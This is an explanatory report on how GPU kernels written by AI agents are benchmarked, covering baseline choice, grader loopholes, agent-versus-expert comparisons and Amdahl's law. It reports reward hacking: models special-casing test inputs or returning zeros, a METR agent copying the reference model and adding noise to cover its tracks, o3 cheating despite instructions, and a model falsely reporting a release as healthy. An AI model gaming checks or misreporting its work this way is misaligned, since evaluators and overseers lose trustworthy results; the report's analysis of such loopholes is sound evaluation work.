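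The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score, because models keep finding new loopholes after evaluators close the old ones. Lin and colleagues require human review before a solution becomes a new baseline, since a false baseline would distort every later score. People also reviewed the problems, and the team removed those whose ambiguous wording had let agents get large speedups. A test program can't settle such cases, because the dispute is over what the task was supposed to require.

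Some submissions were also hard to review because their source code contained ready-made machine code stored as text. Testing can't rule out a data race, a bug in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first. The harmful order may occur so rarely that the kernel passes every test.

A grader's rejections need review too. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's standard test had accepted and their own test had rejected. They judged 16 clearly broken and eight wrong only under a stricter tolerance. The other seven were outside the scope of the test and should not have counted. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports that three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140% because the grader had given them and the reference different random weights. The researchers caught four of their ten measurement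 mistakes by running a known-good kernel through the whole grading process.

Strict rules also exclude some legitimate kernels. Requiring identical output on every run rejects kernels whose threads add up their results in whatever order they finish, even if the differences in output are harmless. SOL-ExecBench relies on PyTorch's standard memory management, which may keep memory it no longer needs. This can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

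The ban on extra streams has a bigger drawback, because honest programs can use streams to run independent operations at the same time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that under their rule a submission may be unable to reproduce a baseline made with torch.compile. They accept this because kernels with a lot of arithmetic already keep the GPU busy and gain little from a second stream. In large training runs, however, engineers use separate streams to exchange data between GPUs while computation continues, and a grader that bans extra streams can't test that skill.

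## Do machine-written kernels beat well-tuned baselines today?

The best agents of 2026 beat plain PyTorch code on most kernel tasks, often by a wide margin. Most of them write kernels that are only slightly faster, or are slower, than those experts have already tuned. In one result from October 2026, a model's kernels were 15% faster than the experts' on average, and almost 50 times as fast as PyTorch.

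### KernelBench with a faster PyTorch

Researchers at Meta and Stanford measured the effect of the baseline in *KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026. In May they had given seven models the usual KernelBench prompt, without letting them run code. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They timed the kernels on H200s and excluded three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5's kernels for those tasks exploited this by returning zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Including them would have raised its average Level 2 speedup from 0.85 to about 0.98.

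The researchers made PyTorch faster by enabling the tensor cores for its matrix multiplications. KernelBench tasks use 32-bit numbers, and by default PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's slower general-purpose units. One line of code switches on TF32, a mode in which the tensor cores multiply slightly rounded inputs. TF32 can make a large multiplication up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks. Under the old rules, a kernel could use TF32 and still pass the correctness test while PyTorch ran without it, so part of the measured speedup came from a setting that any user can change.

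They also made the tests stricter. The standard inputs all lie between 0 and 1. A kernel now has to pass on those inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The table gives each model's average speedup on the tasks it solved, followed by the share of all tasks on which its kernel beat PyTorch.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
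|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (52%) | 0.85 (65%) | 0.92 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 (47%) | 0.73 (63%) | 0.86 (38%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 (35%) | 0.65 (59%) | 0.76 (26%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 (34%) | 0.62 (59%) | 0.63 (24%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 (34%) | 0.62 (55%) | 0.59 (24%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 (35%) | 0.60 (53%) | 0.80 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 (36%) | 0.57 (48%) | 0.77 (30%) |

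No model achieved an average speedup over PyTorch above 1 on any level. Correctness was no longer the main problem. GPT-5.5 solved at least 96% of the tasks on every level, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Level 1, though its kernels there took more than three times as long as PyTorch on average.

### How much came from the baseline and how much from the tests

On Level 2, nearly all of the drop came from letting the PyTorch baseline use TF32, which lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. The stricter tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. Most Level 2 tasks spend their time on a matrix multiplication or convolution, which TF32 speeds up.

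The tests mattered more on Level 1, where they lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17. The new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Many Level 1 tasks are simple operations such as ReLU, where TF32 makes no difference but a model can easily find a shortcut.

On 21% of tasks, only the change to the baseline made a clear difference for at least one of the seven models. Only the change to the tests did so on 12%, and both changes did on 2%.

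The largest false speedup, 374x, came from a kernel for ReLU. The task applies ReLU to a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers. In the standard test these are all positive, so the correct output equals the input. GPT-5.5's code checked whether the input had exactly this size and, if so, returned it unchanged. Testing with negative inputs exposed the shortcut. Testing more sizes would not have, because the code ran a proper ReLU kernel for every other size.

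Checking the speedup against the roofline bound would have exposed it too. Reading and writing a matrix of that size moves 12.9 GB, which takes 2.7 ms at the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. A kernel that actually did this could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second. This one kernel raises the geometric mean over 99 tasks by about 6%.

The model included a working ReLU kernel for other sizes, which suggests it recognised that returning the input isn't a general solution. This is better evidence of deliberate exploitation than anything Sakana published about its memory flaw. But the prompt contains the code that generates the inputs, so a model might treat that code as part of the specification.

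Other kernels failed the new tests because of ordinary bugs. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated variance as the mean of the squares minus the squared mean. This subtraction loses most of the accurate digits when the two numbers are large and nearly equal. The kernel passed on the standard inputs but was off by up to 0.24 when the inputs were three times as large.

A few wrong kernels passed all four sets. One, written by Kimi K2.6, multiplied the entries of a matrix by the wrong labels and had a speedup of 8.3. It passed because the task returns only the average over about a billion entries, and with random data the wrong labels give almost the same average.

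### Is the new baseline fair?

The TF32 baseline probably makes some kernels look worse than they are. A sensible way to solve a Level 2 task is to leave the matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library and write a fused kernel for the remaining steps. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline penalises this approach. If the submitted code doesn't switch on TF32, the library runs the multiplication at the slower 32-bit speed, while the PyTorch baseline runs it on the tensor cores.

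One of their examples fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 was given a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller steps, and it fused the four steps into one kernel. Its code took almost five times as long as PyTorch, a speedup of 0.21. The researchers explain that fusion saves little because the multiplication takes up most of the time. They estimate 0.8 ms for the multiplication and 0.15 ms for the other steps, which explains a small gain but not an almost fivefold slowdown. Running the multiplication without TF32 would explain the slowdown.

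The researchers also ran all the tasks in BF16, a format in which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. This avoids the problem, and training runs commonly use BF16. GPT-5.5 averaged speedups of 0.90 on Level 1, 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3, and five of the seven models averaged above 1 on Level 2. The speedup in the earlier example rose from 0.21 to 1.70.

Fusion can also give a larger speedup in BF16, because the tensor cores multiply BF16 matrices about twice as fast as TF32 ones, so the smaller steps take up a larger share of the total time. But the models made more mistakes in BF16. GPT-5.5's share of correct kernels fell from 99% to 85% on Level 2 and from 96% to 82% on Level 3, and the averages leave out the failures.

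All of these comparisons use PyTorch's eager mode as the baseline. The researchers expect torch.compile to be harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3. The BF16 results therefore show that models can find useful fusions, but not that these fusions are better than the compiler's.

### What an average below 1 means

GPT-5.5's kernels can still be useful despite an average speedup of 0.88, because an engineer would time each kernel, use the ones that beat PyTorch and keep PyTorch for the rest. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52%, 65% and 32% of the tasks on the three levels.

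Suppose a model writes two kernels, with speedups over PyTorch of 2 and 0.5. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5), or 1.0, which suggests that the model achieved nothing. If an engineer discards the slow kernel and keeps PyTorch for that task, that task's speedup becomes 1 and the mean is √(2 × 1), or 1.41.

METR calculated its 2025 average of 1.81 with this fallback, so it measures what a careful user would gain. It can't be compared directly with 0.88, which was calculated without the fallback and describes the typical kernel.

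*KernelBench-Verified* doesn't report an average with the fallback, but its Level 2 results show that the fallback would matter. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about two thirds of the tasks, yet its average speedup was only 0.85, so its remaining kernels must have taken at least 1.6 times as long as PyTorch on average. Without those kernels, the average would be well above 0.85.

The fallback keeps the average from ever falling below 1, so a model whose kernels all fail still scores 1.0. Timing errors also push the result up. If a kernel is exactly as fast as PyTorch but its measured speed is equally likely to be 2% too high or 2% too low, it scores 1.02 half of the time and 1 the other half.

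Leaving out failed kernels can also distort the average speedup. When the researchers tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct kernels on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels themselves were the same, and the average rose because most of those that failed the stricter tolerance were slow.

The speedups also leave out memory use. Fusion usually lowers it, and GPT-5.5's kernels had lower peak memory use than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks, but on only 36% of Level 3 tasks. Across all levels, 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch. Such a kernel may be unusable in a model that already fills the GPU's memory.

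### Agents against expert kernels

The models in this test had to write each kernel without running it. Agents that can test and revise their code do much better. In October 2026, *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) compared five such agents with human experts. Its 26 tasks, some of which involve several GPUs, come from open-source projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, in which experts had found a better method than the obvious PyTorch code. The agents wrote Triton kernels for B200 GPUs and had up to 350 turns per task to compile, test and profile them.

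Li and colleagues measured every kernel against the first correct one that Claude Fable 5 wrote for the task, so a kernel that scores 2 runs twice as fast as that first one. A failed task counts as 0.5. They ran each agent once with only the task and once with a written explanation of the experts' design, but never showed it the experts' code.

| | Score without explanation | Score with explanation |
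|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Expert kernels | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| PyTorch | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Given no explanation, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that were on average 1.15 times as fast as the experts' and 48 times as fast as PyTorch. Claude Opus 4.8's kernels ran at 59% of the experts' speed but were still 25 times as fast as PyTorch.

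The comparison with experts favours the agents somewhat. The agents knew the exact input sizes in advance and could write a separate kernel for each, while one expert implementation had to handle all the sizes in a task. The expert code is also public, so the models may have seen it in training. An average over 26 tasks also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra won on every task. Even so, nothing similar was possible in early 2025, when METR's agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2.

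In a task from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, experts cut the number of large matrix multiplications from ten to four. The PyTorch code changes a large matrix in five steps, each with two multiplications that involve the whole matrix. The experts combine several steps using a smaller square matrix, then apply the result to the large one. This adds some smaller multiplications but gives the same result apart from rounding.

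The explanations had three parts, covering the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques. Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time for the three strongest models. GPT-6 Astra gained most from the part about the algorithm. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the part about low-level techniques than from the part about data movement, so they needed help with implementation as well as ideas.

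In another test, the agents only had to describe a design, and a language-model judge gave GPT-5.6 Sol 72 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 73. But GPT-6 Astra's finished kernels were twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge's scores are rough, but they also suggest that the two models differ less in their ideas than in how well they implement them.

People can also use agents to do expert work. In May 2026, SyFI, a University of Washington team, won a kernel contest at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, with code written entirely by Claude Code and Codex (SyFI, 2026). Because the team worked with the agents, the win isn't evidence of how well agents do alone.

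### Starting from an existing kernel

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much agents speed up code from different starting points. The researchers work at AMD and used its MI300X data-centre GPU. Some tasks start from PyTorch code, others from a kernel in Triton or in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent with several models, in eight combinations, for up to an hour per task. The table shows the range of average speedups across the eight combinations.

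| Starting point and baseline | Tasks | Average speedup | Still correct on new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch code | 24 | 2.19–4.64 | 60–90% |
| HIP kernel | 24 | 1.33–3.31 | 94–100% |
| Triton kernel | 148 | 1.01–1.31 | 91–99% |

The Triton kernels were the hardest to improve. Most come from vLLM, and engineers have usually tuned such production kernels already. The HIP kernels were easier to improve. A language model had helped write them for the benchmark, and people had then reviewed them. A speedup of 3.31 over such a kernel is an improvement on another model's work, so it is weak evidence of how agents compare with experts.

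The last column of the table shows results on input sizes that the agents had not seen. When agents wrote a HIP kernel from scratch, they often hard-coded the known sizes, and up to 40% of the tasks failed on new ones. Hard-coding sizes is allowed in KernelBench but is not acceptable in a general-purpose library. Agents that started from an existing kernel mostly kept its ability to handle other sizes.

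In July 2026, Younesian and colleagues published more detailed results for 44 tasks. On 20 Triton kernels, the five general-purpose agents had median speedups between 0.99 and 1.05. AMD's own agent, GEAKv3, which specialises in kernels, had a median of 1.31.

Most of these gains were smaller than the averages suggest. Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 improved 90% of the Triton kernels with an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.96x, but three quarters of its speedups were 1.20x or less. One or two very large speedups must account for most of the mean.

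The same tests included four kernels from rocPRIM, AMD's library for basic parallel operations such as sorting. The agents had to find and change the code inside the full library. Average speedups ranged from 0.95x to 1.20x. Four tasks is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the one for Triton. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, and GPT-6 Astra might do considerably better.

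### Using the hardware as the baseline

Evaluators can avoid choosing a baseline by comparing kernels with the limits of the hardware, as SOL-ExecBench does. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) does this more simply, scoring each kernel by the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth it achieves. A kernel that moves data at 900 GB/s on a GPU with 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth scores 0.5, regardless of PyTorch's speed. The benchmark's seven tasks include attention, softmax and multiplication with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

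This doesn't prevent cheating. Arledge warns that agents can score well on two of the seven tasks without doing the intended work. One task is to multiply in 8 bits, but agents can convert the numbers to BF16 instead. The other is to write a softmax that corrects its own rounding errors, but agents can leave out the correction and still pass the test, with code that runs about twice as fast.

A hardware limit can also be wrong if an agent changes the algorithm. Li and colleagues tried to use the SOL score on their own tasks, with a bound based on the PyTorch code. Some Muon kernels ran faster than this bound because they needed less arithmetic. This made the score invalid, so Li and colleagues didn't report it. For example, if the bound is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 60 and the new kernel takes 30, the formula gives −1, although the kernel is twice as fast as the baseline.

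PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a different system from METR's agent of the same name, wrote kernels for the 100 tasks in KernelBench Level 1. Its kernels reached 89% of the roofline limit on an H100. They were on average 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile with its default settings, and were faster on 65 tasks. But torch.compile is often slower than eager mode on Level 1, so 1.56 may overstate the gain over PyTorch's best option.

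### Which kernels remain hard

Agents do best when the PyTorch code makes many unnecessary reads and writes to main memory. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 8.5x on GELU, an activation function similar to ReLU. The task's code computes GELU in seven separate operations, each with its own kernel, and GPT-5.5 combined them into one. This is a real gain over the task's code, but PyTorch's built-in GELU function also uses a single kernel.

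Large matrix multiplications and convolutions are much harder to improve, since fusion saves little and the vendors' libraries already run close to the hardware's limit. An agent may match the library for one matrix size after a lot of work. *KernelArc* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which an agent had eight hours and a human-written guide to optimise a single 4096 by 4096 multiplication in BF16. The paper calls this "a deliberately favorable boundary case" and doesn't claim that generated kernels generally beat vendor libraries.

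Production kernels leave less room for improvement too, as the results for vLLM and rocPRIM show. *FastKernels* (2026) also uses production kernels as its baseline, on B200s. A replacement for a production kernel has to be faster on the sizes users need and correct on every size. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can now match expert speed on sizes it is given in advance, but Li and colleagues didn't time its kernels on any others.

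## How do agents compare with human experts under a time limit?

The experts whose kernels GPT-6 Astra matched had no fixed deadline and wrote for many input sizes. A cleaner comparison gives people and agents the same task, the same machine and the same number of hours. In November 2024, METR published one called RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a suite of seven tasks. Anthropic has reported two more. One is a timed test for job applicants, and the other is a kernel task for which the company estimates how many hours an expert would need to reach a given speedup.

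### The tasks and the experts

Neev Parikh of METR described the suite in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. In each task, participants start with a working solution and try to improve its score. In two tasks, the goal is to speed up a GPU kernel or a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data). In three, the goal is to lower a model's prediction error, and one of these requires building a language model without division or exponentials. In the other two, the goal is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions better or to help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust. No task uses more than six GPUs.

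A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching the reference solution, which the task's author usually spent several days on. Scores above 1 are possible, and METR tried to make the tasks hard enough that nobody would run out of improvements to make in eight hours.

On the fine-tuning task, the raw score is the logarithm of the script's running time. METR scales raw scores linearly, so for a running time T the final score is

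score = log(T_start / T) / log(T_start / T_ref)

where T_start is the time of the starting script and T_ref the time of the reference solution. Suppose these are 200 and 50 seconds. A script that takes 100 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 25 seconds scores 1.5. Every halving of the time is worth the same, although the first halving is usually much easier than the third.

METR recruited its experts from professional contacts, PhD students and people who had passed the early rounds of its own hiring process. It assigned tasks to suit each person's background, and most people did a single eight-hour task. The experts could search the web and use chatbots, so their scores don't measure what people can do without AI. The agents also had web access but hardly used it.

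### The kernel that beat every expert

In the kernel task, participants get a slow, simple version of a function and tests that check whether a faster version gives the same output. They may write the faster version in any language. The reference solution and the best human and agent solutions all used Triton.

An agent running o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, wrote the fastest kernel of all, but it wasn't close to the theoretical limit. A METR researcher later combined ideas from o1-preview's and the human experts' solutions into an even faster kernel.

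Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that people struggled with this task. METR's experts were strong machine-learning engineers, but writing kernels is a specialty within that field, and Parikh acknowledged that METR couldn't recruit the best GPU engineers at companies such as NVIDIA. He expected that including them across the suite would have lowered the agents' rankings substantially. So o1-preview beat good engineers at a task many of them seldom do at work, which is a weaker result than beating kernel specialists.

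The best score also depends on the number of attempts. If agents and people were equally good, and agents made 90 attempts at a task while people made 10, an agent would hold the record 90% of the time, because each attempt would be equally likely to be the best. A record is therefore weak evidence of typical skill unless both sides made about the same number of attempts. People held the top score on all six of the other tasks even though agents could easily retry, which makes those results look better for the experts.

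### Many short attempts or one long one

Parikh described agents and human experts working very differently. The agents of 2024 wrote a first solution within minutes and often had some improvement after 15 minutes. Many then got stuck trying variations of the same idea or repeatedly running out of GPU memory. The human experts achieved almost nothing in the first two hours, which they spent reading the code and looking up methods, but their solutions kept improving afterwards.

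An agent that stalls early does better if it starts over from scratch. METR therefore divided each time budget into k separate attempts and counted only the best one, a method known as best-of-k. An agent with eight hours can make one eight-hour attempt, four two-hour attempts or sixteen half-hour attempts. To estimate the result, METR repeatedly drew k runs at random from those it had recorded, took the highest score each time and averaged those scores.

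The effect can be large. In a made-up example, a half-hour attempt scores 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.7 once in ten, for an average of 0.16. The chance that at least one of sixteen attempts scores 0.7 is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, so the best of sixteen averages about 0.59. One long attempt would have to average 0.59 to do as well. A person who is still reading after half an hour scores zero, so taking the best of sixteen such attempts would not raise their score.

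In METR's tests, agents did much better with sixteen half-hour attempts than with one eight-hour attempt. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour attempts, and o1-preview did best with two-hour attempts. With eight hours in total, the agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentile of the human experts. With 64 hours in total, the best agents averaged a score of about 0.6, still somewhat below what people achieved in eight hours.

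METR calculated the human score for the 64-hour budget by taking the best result from eight people who had each worked for eight hours. A single engineer with eight working days could build on what they learned on the first day, so the human scores for long budgets may be too low.

Best-of-k also has requirements that many real tasks don't meet. Parikh pointed out that it fails when an action is hard to reverse or when nobody can measure success directly. In RE-Bench, participants can see their score whenever they want, so they know which attempt to keep, and a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up. Kernel tasks meet both requirements unusually well.

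### What the attempts cost

An eight-hour agent run cost $123 in model fees on average, and METR paid each expert $855 for the same time. Eight agent runs, totaling 64 hours, therefore cost $984, not much more than one expert. On model fees and wages alone, the fairest comparison is between agents with 64 hours and experts with eight, who performed similarly.

Including GPU costs changes the comparison. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, six GPUs cost $96 for eight hours and $768 for 64 hours, which brings the total to $951 for the person and $1,752 for the agents.

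On larger machines, computing costs soon outweigh wages. Half an hour on 1,000 GPUs costs $1,000 at the same price, so sixteen attempts would cost $16,000 before any model fees. Labenz concluded that, in general, best-of-k loses much of its advantage when each attempt uses up something scarce. An engineer who needs only two or three tries is worth far more on a large training run than on a kernel that runs in milliseconds.

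### How later models score

METR has continued to run new models on RE-Bench for its research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete, in which it converts each score into a pass or a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects the results from METR's public logs.

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
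| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

By early 2026 the best model passed almost every time, so RE-Bench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. A pass rate also doesn't show how far a solution exceeded the threshold. o1-preview wrote the record kernel but passed in only 1% of its runs, so a single record is weak evidence of reliability.

The suite has only seven tasks, so mastering one more can raise a model's pass rate by 14 percentage points. That may partly explain why GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5. METR also published the tasks and its agents' transcripts, so later models may have seen some of them in training. The rise from 1% to 97% is far too large for these problems to fully explain, but they make the exact figures for any one model less reliable.

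### Fine-tuning without training

On the other speed task, an agent has to make a script run faster. The script copies a model, converts its format and fine-tunes it on four H100s. The finished model must be nearly identical to one that the original script produced. The grader checks this by adding up the absolute differences between the two models' weights, and the total has to stay below a limit.

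Agents are meant to speed up the same training, for instance by switching off a setting that saves memory but adds computation. But the reference model is stored on the same machine, so an agent can copy it, skip the training and pass the check with a difference of exactly zero.

One of METR's agents cheated on a task in 2024, though no prompt encouraged it to. In the transcript that Labenz read on The Cognitive Revolution, the agent reasoned that copying the reference would satisfy the requirement. It then considered adding small random values to some of the weights to simulate training. Parikh compared the agent to an intern who had misunderstood the task or was following its wording in bad faith. He agreed that the random changes looked like an attempt to cover its tracks.

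In 2025, METR reported that newer models cheated on RE-Bench far more often. On the fine-tuning task, OpenAI's o3 cheated in nearly every run, and several changes to the prompt made little difference.

A software engineer later repeated the experiment with METR's public version of the task. A language model judged the transcripts and classed all ten of o3's runs as reward hacking. o3 kept cheating when the engineer told it that it had to train its own model and could not copy the reference model, and when the prompt presented the task as a request from a colleague. Only a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number of hacked runs, to three out of ten.

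These results count against the idea that o3 had simply misunderstood the task, since its behavior changed when it was threatened with a penalty but not when it was clearly told not to cheat. There were only ten runs per prompt, though, and the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples. This kind of cheating would also invalidate a comparison with human experts, because an agent that copied a model would score far above any expert who trained one for this task.

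### Anthropic's hiring test

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Claude models caught up with applicants for jobs on Anthropic's performance engineering team. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 people have taken the team's take-home test, in which they speed up a program that runs in a simulator of an imaginary AI chip. The program follows many paths down a tree data structure, and its speed is measured by the number of clock cycles it needs. Applicants may use AI tools.

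The imaginary chip resembles Google's TPUs more than a GPU, though like a GPU it has a small fast memory that the programmer manages by hand and instructions that work on several numbers at once. It can also carry out several instructions in the same cycle, and the programmer has to decide which ones to combine. Applicants in the original version began with code that did one thing at a time and had to make it use this parallel hardware.

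Applicants had four hours to complete the test. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all human applicants within the time limit. Hume responded with a new version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle and had a two-hour limit.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in less than an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people did, that memory bandwidth prevented any further gain. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. At two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from an applicant who had relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint makes that run a poor comparison, but Hume also tested Opus 4.5 in a scaffold that let it use more computation, and in that test it beat the best applicant in two hours.

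| Solution | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the scaffold | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the scaffold | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved scaffold | 1,363 |

The two-hour test starts at 18,532 cycles, so a result of 1,790 cycles is a 10.4x speedup. Mintlify's documentation for the public version of the test lists the same result as 82.5x, because that version starts from slower code that takes 147,734 cycles. As with PyTorch baselines, the speedup depends as much on the starting code as on the finished program.

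Opus 4.5 improved with more time, but with diminishing returns. Going from two hours to 11.5 hours reduced its cycle count by only 6%. According to Hume, the best human result with unlimited time was still well ahead of every Claude result. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5, so people may have lost this lead.

The test predicts how well people perform at work. One early applicant scored far above the rest, was hired, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. The same score may mean less for a model, because a person who can optimise an unfamiliar program in a few hours usually has other skills the job requires, such as debugging, and a model may not.

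Hume's attempts to replace the test also suggest that familiarity matters, and kernel benchmarks consist mostly of common problems. His first replacement was about rearranging data in a chip's memory, a problem engineers have faced on many kinds of hardware. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. The next was a set of puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed on the first puzzle Hume tried, and his colleagues did better. He thinks Claude can draw on far more examples of common optimisation problems than any person can, but that this helps less when a problem is strange enough.

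### A kernel task measured in expert hours

Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of new models, include a kernel task. The company estimates that an expert would need about one hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours for 200× and 40 hours for 300×. According to their cards, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a best speedup of 252×, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 222.5× with Anthropic's standard scaffold. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reached 399× according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of its card.

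These speedups are much larger than the 1 to 3 that agents usually achieve over PyTorch, but only because the starting program is extremely slow. The hours of work are more informative, but they don't rise evenly with the speedup. Going from a speedup of 4 to 200 takes seven hours, and going from 200 to 300 takes another 32. Near the top, a small difference in speed therefore counts as several days of work, and any error in Anthropic's estimates has the same effect.

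Claude Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on the scaffold. Anthropic measured a best speedup of 190 times with its standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. The model would seem to do the equivalent of less than eight hours of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 hours with the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its usual tools were limiting the model's performance.

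The figures also compare an expert's single project with the best of Anthropic's 30 runs of the task. Comparing maximums can put models in the wrong order. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best run achieved a lower speedup than Opus 4.5's, yet Anthropic describes Opus 4.6's overall performance on the task as substantially higher, presumably because its typical runs had improved. The mean speedups of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were all above 100, so their good results were not just rare accidents.

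Anthropic used to report two other variants of the task, which forbade certain optimisations. It dropped them because recent models often used those optimisations anyway and the grader failed to detect this. Anthropic partly blames its own scaffold, which pushes the model towards forbidden changes by repeatedly asking whether it could do more. The variants' names, "multicore" and "vec", match steps in the original hiring test. It seems likely that the kernel task is a version of that test, in which case results on the two are not independent evidence that Claude has caught up with experts.

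A separate task in the cards is closer to training. The model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on a CPU, and Anthropic estimates that an expert needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5×. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports 69.6× for Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. The program doesn't use a GPU, so the result is some evidence of skill at making training code efficient, but not of skill at splitting training across many machines.

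### What a short, self-contained task leaves out

A time limit favours agents. Hume found that people usually spend half of a two-hour test reading the code and working out the problem. An engineer at work learns the code once and then uses that knowledge for months. Someone who already knows a training system may need only minutes to see why it has slowed down, and a test on unfamiliar code can't measure that advantage.

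The tasks are also small enough to understand completely. Each has one program or function to improve, a correctness test and a number that shows progress. In a large codebase, an engineer first has to find which part is worth speeding up and what else depends on it. Anthropic's staff listed keeping track of large codebases and managing ambiguous, week-long tasks among Opus 4.6's weaknesses.

Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely and five said it was likely or already possible. The company then questioned those five again and concluded that none of them really believed it. Anthropic doesn't mention questioning the other eleven again, so the final count of zero may be too low. But even in the first count, most respondents did not think a model capable of 40 hours of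 expert kernel work could do a junior colleague's job.

The gap remained in June 2026. Anthropic wrote in its card for Mythos 5 that recent models had passed the best human results on many of its automated research tasks. It no longer relies on those tasks to judge whether a model could automate AI research. It now judges this partly by how the model performs in daily use, where Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research engineers, especially the senior ones. In one case, the model was monitoring a software release and checked for only one kind of error. It reported that everything was healthy while tens of thousands of errors of another kind were accumulating.

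## How much does a faster kernel speed up a whole workload?

Companies pay for whole workloads, such as training a model or answering users' queries, and each kernel is only part of a workload. Making one kernel twice as fast may nearly halve the workload's cost or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how much of the running time that kernel took before. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab introduced KernelBench, it wrote that progress on the benchmark "directly translates to faster practical kernels", which leaves open how much whole workloads would speed up.

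### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967. Suppose a workload takes time T, and one kernel accounts for a share p of it. If a new kernel is s times as fast, that part shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. The new total is

T_new = (1 − p)T + pT/s

Dividing T by T_new gives the speedup of the whole workload, which is Amdahl's law:

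overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The share of the original time saved is p × (1 − 1/s).

If a kernel takes 10% of a workload's running time and becomes twice as fast, the running time falls by 0.10 × 1/2, or 5%. Making the same kernel ten times as fast would cut the running time by 9%, and no speedup of that kernel could cut it by more than 10%. Making a kernel that takes 60% of the running time just 1.2 times as fast would also cut it by 10%.

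When several kernels improve, their time savings add up. A benchmark measures only the speedups, so someone has to profile a real workload to find each kernel's share of the runtime. Adding the savings assumes that operations run one after another. If a kernel runs at the same time as something slower, speeding it up doesn't shorten the total runtime.

### How much of the time generated kernels can reach

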